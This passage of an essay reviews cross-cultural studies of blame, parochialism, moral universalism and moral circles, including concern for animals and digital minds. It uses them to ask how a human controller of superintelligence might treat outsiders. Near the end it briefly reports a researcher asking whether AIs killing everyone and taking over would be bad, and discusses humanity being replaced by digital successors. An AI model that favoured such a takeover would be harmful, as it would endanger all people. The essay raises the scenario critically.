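Societies also differ in whom they blame. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told people in ten societies short stories about wrongdoing. In one, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. In another, a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, either knowing the insecticide is poisonous or believing it is safe.

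People in Los Angeles thought an honest mistake excused such acts almost completely, but people in most of the other societies did not. In *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, a post on the website Cognition and Culture, Hugo Mercier points to the islanders of Yasawa in Fiji, who judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional.

Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe later argued in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) that it is a mistake to sort societies into those that care about intentions and those that do not. They point out that people in all ten societies accepted some excuses for hitting a man, including self-defence and the need to get past him to put out a dangerous fire.

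Societies also differed in how they judged particular acts, and these differences explained about twice as much of the variation as differences in the overall weight they gave to intentions. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who rely on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything in the supply, so mistakenly thinking it was safe is a poor excuse.

They give similar examples from Madagascar and the United States. Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings failed crops and children's deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related, but the same people distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. American law usually takes intentions into account, but it makes the owner of a wild animal pay for any damage the animal does, even if the owner could not have foreseen it.

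Barrett and Saxe's argument gives some support to a common core, since people everywhere seem able to consider intentions and sometimes do. But a controller would still have to decide when intentions count. Barrett and Saxe cite a survey of ethnographies that looked for collective guilt, in which a whole family or group answers for what one member did. The survey found it in 45 of the 71 societies with enough information. After a failed revolt, one controller might spare the rebels' families because they knew nothing about it, while another might think their ignorance was irrelevant, and both could believe they were acting justly.

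### Whom to save

For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Visitors chose, for example, whether to spare an older person or a child. Millions of people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million of these decisions.

People in most countries preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. Sophos' *Self driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice* (2018) describes three broad clusters of countries that the researchers found. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. People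 in the Western cluster had a marked preference for saving children, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*. That preference was weaker in the Eastern cluster, where many countries have a tradition of respect for elders.

The participants were volunteers who had found the website, so they don't represent their countries, and they might choose differently in a real emergency. But the differences between countries probably don't result only from who visited the site, because they correlated with differences in the countries' institutions and cultural traditions.

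People outside rich countries can also be willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, participants mostly accepted such sacrifices in versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one other person's death. A controller from almost anywhere might therefore be willing to kill some people to benefit others, but controllers might disagree about whose lives count most.

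### How much does nationality tell you?

All these comparisons are between averages, and people within each society also differ. In the 2005 experiments by Henrich and colleagues, the group someone belonged to accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers. In the 2006 experiments, it accounted for about 34 percent of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept.

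These percentages imply that two people from different groups do not differ much more than two people from the same group. If 12 percent of the variation is between groups, the typical gap between people from different groups is only about 7 percent larger than between people from the same group (√(1/0.88) ≈ 1.07). At 34 percent, it is about 23 percent larger.

Some of the variation within groups may not reflect lasting differences in character. Most people made only one offer, and someone might have offered more on another day. The offers also may not be a valid measure of people's concern for others, a question that the 2026 paper *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* examines.

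The Global Preference Survey has a much larger sample and relies mainly on questions instead of a single game. It measured altruism, trust, reciprocity, patience and willingness to take risks among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) reports substantial differences between countries, but even larger differences between people in the same country.

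We would therefore learn little about a controller's character from their nationality. Their age, sex, education and wealth might not help much either, since Henrich and colleagues found that these rarely predicted how people played. A forgiving person from Muscat would probably be a better controller than a vindictive one from Boston, even though students in Boston cooperated more on average.

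## Do care and fairness extend to outsiders?

People who endorse care in a questionnaire may be thinking only of those close to them. To learn whom a value covers, researchers have to vary who the other person is and see whether people behave differently. Three large recent studies did this in many countries. All found parochialism, the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders, but their results differ on how much it varies between countries.

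### Compatriots and foreigners

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma online. Each player had 10 units of money and decided how many to give to a partner, who faced the same choice. The experimenters doubled every gift. If both gave everything, each ended up with 20 units instead of 10, but a player who kept everything while the partner gave everything ended up with 30.

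Each player made 12 of these decisions, each with a new partner, and never learned what the partners did. Four partners came from the player's own country, four came from other countries, and four had no stated nationality. Players gave away 41 percent of their money on average. In all 42 countries they gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was fairly small, at 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely giving varied). Most of the money was hypothetical, but the researchers paid some players in Brazil, India and Poland real money, and those players behaved no differently.

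To test whether people favour their own group only to protect their reputation in it, the researchers told players that half of their choices would appear on a website under a nickname and the other half would stay private. Players gave more in public, but they favoured compatriots just as much in private. A controller with no reputation to protect might therefore still favour their own group, although a nickname is a weak form of publicity, so reputation may still play some part. Players also expected compatriots to give more, and this expectation was linked to how much they favoured them. A controller would not depend on anyone giving something back, so that reason for favouritism might disappear.

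### Loyalty to a new team

People might favour their own side only when it has a long history, as nations do. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, removed that history by creating new teams during the experiment. They assigned 1,850 people to teams based on a colour identification task, then had each compete against a member of the other team for a small bonus. The players then made 58 choices between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player would get much more.

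The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other player was a teammate. At that ratio, someone who is generous to the other team 20 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would be generous to a teammate about 53 percent of the time. Players showed this favouritism in every country studied. If people will favour a team they joined minutes ago, a controller could easily come to favour the staff who helped them take power, even without any strong national or religious loyalty.

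More generous players discriminated more between the teams, although this reversed in some countries. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a player who gives nothing to anyone treats both teams equally, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a kind controller would not be kind to everyone. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that many earlier measures therefore classify selfish people as impartial.

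Five studies, whose participants included German students and rival football fans, measured generosity and equal concern for outsiders separately. Participants first divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. Participants were generous in the first task in 57 percent of the measurements, and in about three quarters of those they also showed equal concern for insiders and outsiders in the second. When participants were selfish in the first task, they showed equal concern in only about a fifth of the measurements. A generous controller would therefore probably be better for outsiders than a selfish one, even if the controller's own group gained more from that generosity.

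Some of Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's players took little interest in teams. Webcam eye-tracking showed that in 53 percent of choices, players never looked at the part of the screen that showed the other player's team. Before a final game, the researchers asked players whether they wanted to know the other player's team. Those who said yes gave about 10 percent less to outsiders than to teammates. Those who said no but found out anyway did not discriminate significantly. A minority who actively look for group differences may therefore account for much of the average favouritism. The participants were mostly young people recruited online, who read the instructions in English, so they don't represent their countries.

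### Dividing money between other people

The third study, *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), surveyed nationally representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in their own currency, and had to divide it all between two other people with the same standard of living, so they could keep none of it. Some questions paired a stranger from the respondent's country with a member of the respondent's own group, such as a relative, a friend, a neighbour or someone of the same religion. Another paired a random compatriot with a random person from anywhere in the world.

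The answers measure moral universalism, the trait of showing the same altruism to strangers as to members of one's own groups. Suppose a respondent gives weight *a* to the insider's interests and weight *b* to the stranger's. On the standard assumption of logarithmic utility, under which extra money matters less the more someone already has, the respondent will give the stranger a share of *b*/(*a* + *b*), so an even split means equal weights. In the average country, people gave 37.5 percent to the person from anywhere in the world. Someone who gives that share counts the foreigner's interests 0.6 times as much as the compatriot's (37.5/62.5).

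The moral universalism score depends only on the ratio of the weights, so it doesn't measure how much a person cares about anyone. Someone who cares deeply about everyone and someone who hardly cares whether others live or die could both split the money evenly. A controller with a perfect score might therefore treat everyone equally badly.

Across all the questions, the average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. About 27 percent of respondents split the money equally, while 6 percent always gave everything to their own group. People in that 6 percent might still care about strangers, because if they thought a person's second $500 was worth as much as the first, they would give all of it to whomever they preferred even slightly. But some of them may give strangers no weight, and an average share of 37 percent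 is no evidence of how such a person would act as a controller.

Men, older people and richer people were slightly less universalist. Men gave the more distant person about 2 percentage points less than women did, a difference too small to predict much about any one man. People in rich countries were not more universalist either. This is compatible with the finding that people in market societies make larger offers to strangers. The two studies measured different things, and someone can be generous to a stranger but still much more generous to a cousin.

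The interviewers asked half of the respondents what division would be "morally right". This wording lowered the share for the respondent's own group by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4 percent. Many people apparently think they ought to favour their own group, so a controller of superintelligence could do so with a clear conscience.

### Does the survey measure what it should?

About 11 percent of the answers gave more to the stranger than to the insider. Among the respondents who answered this way, those who gave the stranger more were less likely to have helped a stranger in the past month, which suggests that unusual kindness does not explain these answers. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these respondents, or their interviewers, had mixed up the two recipients, and reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of respondents. Nearly all the results are similar without this correction.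 The main exception is the evidence that living in a democracy makes people more universalist, which is not statistically significant without it.

In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026) criticize the wording of an earlier survey, which told Americans to assume recipients had the same income. The same income buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States, and it may come with more or less wealth and a very different social position. Respondents might therefore imagine a foreigner as better off and give them less. The global survey's phrase "the same standard of living" avoids most of this problem, although a foreigner with an American standard of living could still be among the richest people in their country.

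Another of their criticisms does apply to the global survey. A Christian in the United States who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American knows that the random American is probably Christian too, since about 70 percent of Americans are. An even split may show only that the respondent treats Christians equally. To fix this, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne would specify that the stranger doesn't belong to the group. The criticism suggests that the survey overstates universalism towards people of other religions or ethnic groups. It matters less for the question about foreigners, since a random person from anywhere in the world is unlikely to be from the respondent's own country, unless that country is as large as India or China.

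### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Group | Decision | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | Nation | Keep money or give it to a partner who may also give | Very small |
| Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup | New team | Keep more or give up a little for another player | Substantial |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Family, friends, neighbours, religion, ethnicity, nation | Divide money between two other people | Substantial |

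The type of group cannot fully explain the disagreement, because countries in the survey differed at least as much on the question about foreigners as on those about relatives, friends and neighbours. Self-interest probably explains more. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who kept nearly everything had little left to favour anyone with, and players also had to guess whether their partner would give. Both factors would make it harder to see differences in how much people valued compatriots over foreigners, and the survey removed both.

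But Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's players also had their own money at stake, and favouritism still varied considerably between countries. Their samples averaged about 90 people per country, compared with more than 400 in the prisoner's dilemma study, and how well participants knew English may also have varied. Some of the differences between countries could be due to who took part.

The studies agree better about individuals, as both show that nationality is a poor guide to any one person. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard deviation of favouritism was 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so nationality accounted for about 1 percent of the variation. In the survey it accounted for 8.4 percent, though some of the rest is measurement error.

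*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024), a later reanalysis of the prisoner's dilemma data, found that 48 percent of players gave more to compatriots than to others, 32 percent gave less, and 20 percent treated them the same. The average hides these differences. Some of this variation is chance, since a player who varied their gifts at random would probably end up giving more to one group than the other.

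### Wrongs done far away

Morality doesn't strictly require giving money to outsiders, so people might favour their own group in gifts and still think it just as wrong to rob or beat an outsider as one of their own. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 237 adults. Five of the societies were small-scale, including the Tsimane and the Yasawans, and the other two were a Ukrainian village and residents of Californian cities.

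The researchers described seven wrongs, among them a man stealing a stranger's money, a man beating his wife without provocation and a man raping a woman he did not know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

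In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely if they were distant in time or place. In four societies, people also judged the acts less severely if an authority approved of them, and there were weaker trends in the same direction in the other three. The Ukrainian villagers' judgments shifted most and the Yasawans' least, with the Californians in the middle. In general, people still thought the acts were wrong.

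Some participants may have been reporting what people in the other time or place would think. Fessler and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely to explain the pattern. People often imagine that the past was more moral than the present, so participants should have expected people then to be stricter.

Nearly everyone under a world ruler would live far from that ruler. If the ruler's judgments worked like those of Fessler's participants, officials robbing or beating people on another continent would seem less urgent to the ruler than the same acts nearby. The ruler would also be the highest authority, so anything they approved might seem less bad to the officials who had to carry it out.

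### Can people come to include everyone?

Parochialism depends on where people draw the boundary of their group, which can change. The Iban of Borneo once took the heads of outsiders to cure the sick or rescue souls. They considered killing a member of their own group as serious as incest, and partly defined the group as the people who did not take each other's heads. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* recounts that colonial and later state governments banned head-hunting by force. Many Iban now also consider themselves Malaysians and work alongside their former enemies. Their sympathies widened within two centuries, but only after more powerful governments had forced them to stop head-hunting, and nobody could use such force against a controller of superintelligence.

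Some people identify with humanity as a whole. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, studied more than 11,000 people in the United States and five Asian societies. They used questionnaires about identification with all humanity, openness to other cultures and concern for the world to sort people into three levels of "global consciousness". In one prisoner's dilemma, people at the highest level gave 56 percent of their money to a foreign partner, while those at the lowest gave 45 percent. The gap between what people gave to compatriots and to foreigners was 2.6 percentage points at the highest level and 6 at the lowest.

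So people with a wider identity were less parochial, but still parochial to some degree. The effects were also small, with global consciousness accounting for less than 3 percent of the variation in gifts to foreigners. When the researchers ran a similar game about three months after measuring global consciousness, people at the highest level again favoured compatriots less, but no longer gave significantly more to foreigners. The study is also correlational, so it cannot show that changing a person's identity would change their behaviour.

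People don't seem to have to give up their narrower loyalties to gain a wider one. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) reports experiments in six countries, including Russia, Iran and South Africa, in which people who identified with humanity supported local and national goals no less strongly than global ones. *Local Reasons to Give Globally* (Buchan, Jeong and Ward, 2017) found in South Korea and the United States that strong identification with a local group can extend to the whole world. But *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2018) found that people were less attached to the world, on average, than to their nation or locality.

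A narrower group can also draw support away from a wider one. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025) put players into "global" groups of six, each made up of two "local" groups of three. In every round, players could keep a coin or invest it. If four of the six invested globally, all six received 2 coins. When players could only invest globally, they did so 68 percent of the time. Global investment fell to 45 percent when they could also invest locally, which paid each member of a local group 2 coins if two of the three did so. Players kept their coins about as often as before, so they had mostly redirected their cooperation to the smaller group. Raising the global reward to 2.5 coins brought global investment back to 61 percent.

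The local option may have attracted people partly because it needed only two investors to succeed. Still, the results suggest that people can act for the benefit of a large group and then stop when a smaller group competes with it. A controller with vast resources would face fewer such choices, but favours that depend on rank, such as authority over others, would remain scarce.

### Caring less, not caring and wishing harm

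How much any of this matters depends on what lies behind it. Two people who both favour their own group may have very different attitudes to everyone else. Böhm and colleagues express the possibilities in a formula for how much a person values an outcome:

*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ

Here *x* is what the person gets, *x*ᵢ is what a member of their own group gets and *x*ₒ is what an outsider gets. The weights *α* and *γ* measure how much the person cares about the group member and the outsider, respectively. If *α* is 0.5, someone with a *γ* of 0.1 cares less about outsiders than about their own group but still wants outsiders to do well. With a *γ* of 0, they don't care what happens to outsiders, and with a *γ* of −0.1, they prefer that outsiders do badly.

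These differences may hardly affect how ordinary people act, because a small wish to help or harm foreigners is rarely worth the effort of acting on it. For a controller they could be decisive. On Herd's argument, a *γ* barely above zero would be enough for the controller to help outsiders, because a superintelligence would make helping almost effortless. At exactly zero, outsiders would be safe only while they were not in the way of something the controller wanted, which is also the usual worry about an unaligned AI. Below zero, outsiders would be in danger, because cruelty would be almost effortless too.

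Romano and colleagues looked for hostility by comparing gifts to foreigners with gifts to partners of unknown nationality. They concluded that players were favouring compatriots, not trying to disadvantage foreigners. But as they acknowledge, the prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to detecting a wish to harm. The worst a player could do was give nothing, so someone who hated foreigners and someone who didn't care about them would play the same way. Most players also had no particular quarrel with the 16 countries their foreign partners came from.

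In the later study by Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 12,863 people from 51 countries took part in an online contest where they could spend money to take an opponent's money or to defend their own. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people spent more on attacking compatriots than on attacking foreigners. The researchers call this the nasty neighbour effect, after similar behaviour in other animals. In the follow-up studies, the effect was stronger in people who felt that they were competing with compatriots for scarce resources. Attackers could profit by winning, so their spending could reflect greed, malice or both. The results still suggest that a controller who saw compatriots as rivals could put them in more danger than foreigners.

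To isolate malice, an experiment must let people help their own group both with and without hurting another. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had 395 German football fans play such a game. Each fan belonged to a group of three and had €40, which they could keep or spend to benefit their group. In one version, those who spent the money chose whether the other group would also lose money. In another, they chose whether the other group would also gain money. Neither choice changed the cost to them or the benefit to their own group.

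In the first version, 23 percent of the fans chose to harm the other group. They did so no more often against bitter rivals than against fans of the same club, so their main motive may have been to win the game. In the second version, 60 percent of those who faced bitter rivals spent their money in the way that denied the rivals any benefit.

Weisel and Böhm repeated the game with 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. Some of them faced supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party, whom they saw as morally opposed to them. Among those who spent their money, about half harmed the far-right group when they had that option, and 85 percent declined to help it when they could have done so at no cost. Many people therefore avoid harming even those they despise, but far fewer will help them for free. This is a problem for the idea that a controller of superintelligence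 would help everyone because it cost nothing.

*In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* describes a similar result for two rival political camps, the Reds and the Yellows. Both gave more to their own side, and less to their opponents, than to neutral people. The same experiment found some favouritism in artificial groups but no discrimination against the other side. Experiments with artificial groups may therefore underestimate how badly people would treat a real enemy.

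The review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* concludes that love of one's own group is usually the stronger motive in these games. But it also describes pleasure in outsiders' misfortunes as a distinct response, not simply a lack of sympathy. Across 186 small-scale societies, hostility towards other ethnic groups was unrelated to how strongly people felt they belonged to their own, which suggests that the two attitudes may also vary independently between societies. If the same is true of individuals, a controller's devotion to their own people would not show whether they wished anyone else harm.

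## Would animals and digital minds be protected?

A controller of superintelligence would also decide what happens to animals and, if they are possible, to digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated creatures that can feel pleasure or pain. Either group could far outnumber humans, so a controller who treated every human well could still be responsible for enormous suffering.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1981 that this circle has expanded over history, from family and tribe to nations, to humanity and, for some people, to animals. He attributes much of this expansion to reason. People who have to justify their conduct to others need reasons that don't simply favour themselves, and it is hard to find one that applies only to their own tribe or species. If Singer is right, a controller with unlimited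 time to think might come to include everyone.

### How wide are people's circles?

Singer's circle had only an inside and an outside. Psychologists later developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which *Moral expansiveness short form* describes as a way to capture the "graded nature of inclusion".

Respondents place 30 entities in a drawing of concentric circles. The entities include relatives, outsiders, villains, plants, and animals of high and low sentience. An entity scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside, so totals run from 0 to 90.

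Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, gave the scale to 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.93, almost exactly the midpoint. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in scores.

The total score doesn't show where animals rank. One person can score 45 by putting half of the 30 entities in the inner circle and the rest outside, and another can do so by putting half in the outer circle and half on the fringes. The first person gives 15 entities no moral weight, while the second gives all 30 some. If a superintelligence could help everyone using few resources, the second person would probably be a much safer controller.

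People also disagree about which beings deserve more concern. Kirkland and colleagues cite research in which some people valued people outside their own group above animals and ecosystems, while others did the reverse. A controller who cared a great deal about whales might therefore care little about foreigners.

### Humans before animals

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species. Singer and other critics compare it to racism. Defenders of human priority often reply that humans matter more because they can reason and plan. Critics answer that some people with severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia lack these abilities, yet nearly everyone thinks these people matter more than animals.

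Most people put humans first. In the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, the preference for sparing humans over animals was one of the two strongest worldwide. But this preference may be partly learned. For *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks and Caviola asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. When one boat held a human and the other a dog, 85 percent of adults saved the human and 8 percent saved the dog. Among children, 35 percent saved the human, 28 percent the dog, and the rest could not decide. When the second boat held 100 dogs, 71 percent of children saved the dogs, while 61 percent of adults still saved the human.

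Children and adults both valued pigs less than dogs, but most children would still save ten pigs rather than one human. Children gave similar answers in a second study, which asked what someone who always does the right thing would do, so they were probably not just reporting which animals they liked. They also rated the intelligence and sentience of humans, dogs and pigs much as adults did. Wilks and Caviola suggest that adults' much stronger preference for humans is an ideology that people absorb in adolescence.

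To separate the effect of species from that of intelligence, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told children and adults in the United States and Spain about a magical snowfall in *Becoming Speciesist*. The snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less clever, but all of them could feel the same pain and emotions. The researchers scored each choice between saving a person and saving a monkey from −1 (person) to 1 (monkey). When both were equally clever, the average was −0.62 for American adults and −0.14 for American children, and −0.60 for Spanish adults and −0.18 for Spanish children.

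Adults also tended to save the cleverer of two people or two monkeys. When they had to choose between a clever person and a monkey cleverer than any human, they were much closer to evenly divided. A highly intelligent digital mind might therefore earn some respect, but a simple one might earn little, because it would be neither human nor clever. Simple minds would probably also be the cheapest to create in huge numbers.

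How strongly people prefer humans depends heavily on the set-up. Spanish adults were roughly evenly divided between one person and five equally clever monkeys, while American adults showed a much stronger preference for humans when the alternative was 100 dogs. All these choices were hypothetical, and the participants came from Western countries.

### Farmed animals

Someone who would save a human before any number of pigs might still be kind to pigs when no human life is at stake. Farming is a better test of that kindness, because most people would lose only a familiar and cheap kind of food by sparing animals.

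*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) found overwhelming support among Americans for protecting animals' welfare. Yet in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), 90 percent of the Americans surveyed described themselves as meat-eaters, and only 3 percent as vegetarian or vegan. Worldwide, farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, which is about ten animals for every person alive.

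People who eat meat may still care about animals. They may believe that farms treat animals well, or that killing an animal quickly after a decent life isn't wrong. But many farms keep animals in conditions that would horrify their customers, and most customers keep buying. This can happen without anyone hating animals, as long as people care less about them than about price, taste and habit.

A superintelligence could change those incentives by producing identical meat without animals. Farming may therefore be a poor guide to what a controller would do once sparing animals required almost no sacrifice. It is better evidence that ordinary, decent people can tolerate vast suffering, and even pay for it, without feeling that they are doing anything wrong.

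### What would people grant to digital minds?

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked about "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including through perception, pleasure and pain. The table shows the median probability each group gave to an AI with this ability existing.

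| Group | By 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| American public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 Americans whether sentient AI already exists. Seventeen percent said yes, 45 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure. Belief had not grown since the year before, when the Sentience Institute found that 20 percent thought some AIs were sentient. But *AI and Consciousness* (2026) says the public is increasingly ready to see current AI as conscious, and cites a study in which most Americans thought there was at least some possibility that large language models are conscious. Many people seem to consider it possible without being ready to say yes. AI has also advanced greatly since 2024, so opinions may have changed.

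People might give an AI little protection even if they believed it had experiences. Dreksler and colleagues asked survey respondents what protections an AI should have if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Support for protecting its welfare was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Respondents were divided on whether to protect such an AI for its own sake, but agreed more readily that it should have duties, such as treating others well and answering for its actions. Factory farming persists despite overwhelming support for animal welfare, so this weaker support is little assurance that digital minds would be protected.

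The researchers also asked how confident people would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before they would give it any moral consideration. The median answer was 67 percent for the public and 65 percent for AI researchers. A controller who followed that rule could create a trillion minds that had a 50 percent chance of being able to suffer, and ignore their welfare. Both groups put the chance that humans could recognize subjective experience in an AI at only 60 percent, so better evidence might not come in time.

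Another way to protect digital minds is not to create them. Pauketat and colleagues found that 66 percent of Americans would ban the development of sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. Some supporters may want to spare such an AI from suffering, but others may be afraid of it. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Only 31 percent of the public in that survey favoured a ban and 41 percent opposed it, so the wording or the sample evidently matters. Even if a ban were in place, a controller of superintelligence could ignore it.

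### Would creatures made for a purpose suffer?

Suppose a controller gives ten billion people wonderful lives and has ten trillion digital minds do the work. If just 1 percent of those minds suffer, ten of them suffer for every happy human, and this could happen even if the controller isn't cruel and doesn't know they are suffering.

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka gives two reasons to doubt that this would happen. The first is that a creature optimized for a purpose would probably be unable to suffer. The best way to produce meat would be a mass of muscle and fat cells, or more likely something like a factory, rather than a cow. Suffering exists because it helped animals survive and reproduce, so someone designing a mind from scratch for another purpose would have no reason to include it. The second is that even if the best design did involve suffering, a controller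 would need only a "cosmically minuscule" amount of concern to choose a different one.

AI researchers' opinions give the first argument some support. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI would need subjective experience to match humans at various tasks. Most of the public thought it would need it to match a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but most AI researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the tasks.

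But a mind can have an ability that its work doesn't require. Breeders have spent decades optimizing chickens for meat, yet the chickens can still suffer, because breeding modifies an existing animal instead of designing a meat source from scratch. AI developers also start from something that exists when they train models on human writing, and anyone who copied a human brain into a computer would presumably copy its capacity for pain. A superintelligence might eventually replace all such minds with more efficient ones, but they could suffer a great deal before then.

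The argument also works better for food and labour than for things people value because they are real. A commenter on Habryka's essay gives the example of a controller who loves authentic wilderness and cares little about what happens to the animals in it. Such a controller might fill other planets with forests where animals starve, fall ill and eat one another, and would reject painless mechanical deer because they aren't real. Someone who wanted realistic simulations of history could create suffering for the same reason.

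Habryka considers controllers who want admirers, or enemies to conquer, and guesses that the ideal mind for either role would have little capacity for suffering left. That depends on what the controller wants. A mindless crowd would satisfy someone who only wants applause, but some people want to be admired by someone who could have despised them. Habryka accepts that some people might want relationships in which the other side really suffers, but thinks such people are rare.

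Habryka also asks why a controller would create large numbers of beings they don't care about. One possible reason is that the beings would be useful. People breed billions of chickens because they want meat, not because they want chickens to exist.

The second argument, about minuscule concern, can be written as a condition. A controller will prevent some suffering if

*p* × *w* × *s* > *c*

where *p* is the probability, in the controller's view, that the beings can suffer, *w* is how much weight the controller gives their suffering, *s* is the amount of suffering and *c* is what the controller gives up by preventing it. Suppose *s* is a million, *c* is 1 and *p* is one half. Then any *w* above two millionths is enough. Habryka is therefore right that hardly any concern is needed when *c* is small.

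As with human outsiders, the argument fails if *w* is exactly zero. In the discussion under the essay, Habryka thinks it "quite likely" that some people have no concern at all for some other people, and doubts only that anyone cares about nobody else. But a controller's love for their children doesn't protect animals or digital minds unless the controller also has some concern for those beings. The Moral Expansiveness Scale lets respondents place an entity entirely outside the circle of moral concern, and people may be even more willing to do that with a kind of mind they have never encountered.

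It also fails if the controller treats *p* as zero whenever the evidence falls short of some threshold, as the answers to Dreksler and colleagues' question suggest many people would. And *c* is large if the controller values the thing that causes the suffering, as the lover of wilderness does. An honest superintelligence could correct a controller's mistake about whether a creature feels pain, if the controller asked and believed the answer, but it could not make the controller care about that pain.

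### Can the circle shrink?

Singer describes a long-run trend, and Kirkland and colleagues support his account by citing a 10- to 50-fold fall in violent deaths in Europe between the Middle Ages and the 20th century. But less violence between humans doesn't necessarily mean more concern for other species. Industrial farming spread in the same century that the animal rights movement began.

Individuals don't simply widen their moral circles as they grow up, either. *The developmental origins of moral concern* found that older children excluded fewer entities entirely but showed no more concern in total. This may be because people have limited compassion, so including more beings leaves less for each. Caviola and colleagues cite studies in which 5-year-olds tended to put more animals at the centre of their circles, while 10-year-olds put more humans there and put animals nearer the edge. Adolescents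 downgraded animals further. If children learn this from their culture, they could also learn the opposite, but a controller of superintelligence would have the power to decide what they were taught.

Among the adults in Wilks and Caviola's first study, older people favoured humans over dogs more strongly than younger people did. That could mean each generation is kinder to animals than the last, or people become less kind to them with age. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for a controller who might live for centuries.

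Distrust may also narrow a person's moral circle. Kirkland and colleagues found that people who trusted others less than their compatriots did had smaller circles. The link was weak, and the causation could run either way, but someone who had fought their way to absolute power might have learned to trust nobody.

A very wide moral circle can also endanger humans. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took over. It also says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares care about minds of every kind, but they warn that a superintelligence might not be conscious and probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing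 minds. A controller who let digital successors replace humanity out of sincere concern for them could therefore leave a universe in which nobody feels anything.

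## How do people with ordinary moral values come to commit atrocities?

Sincere moral concern can also lead people to kill directly. A man may kill his sister because her love affair has disgraced the family and he believes a good brother has no choice. Such killings are moralized violence, which those who commit it regard as right or required. The argument for trusting any human controller depends on care and fairness outweighing the other values humans share, but if moralized violence is common, loyalty, justice and even care can become reasons to kill.

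### Violence to put a relationship right

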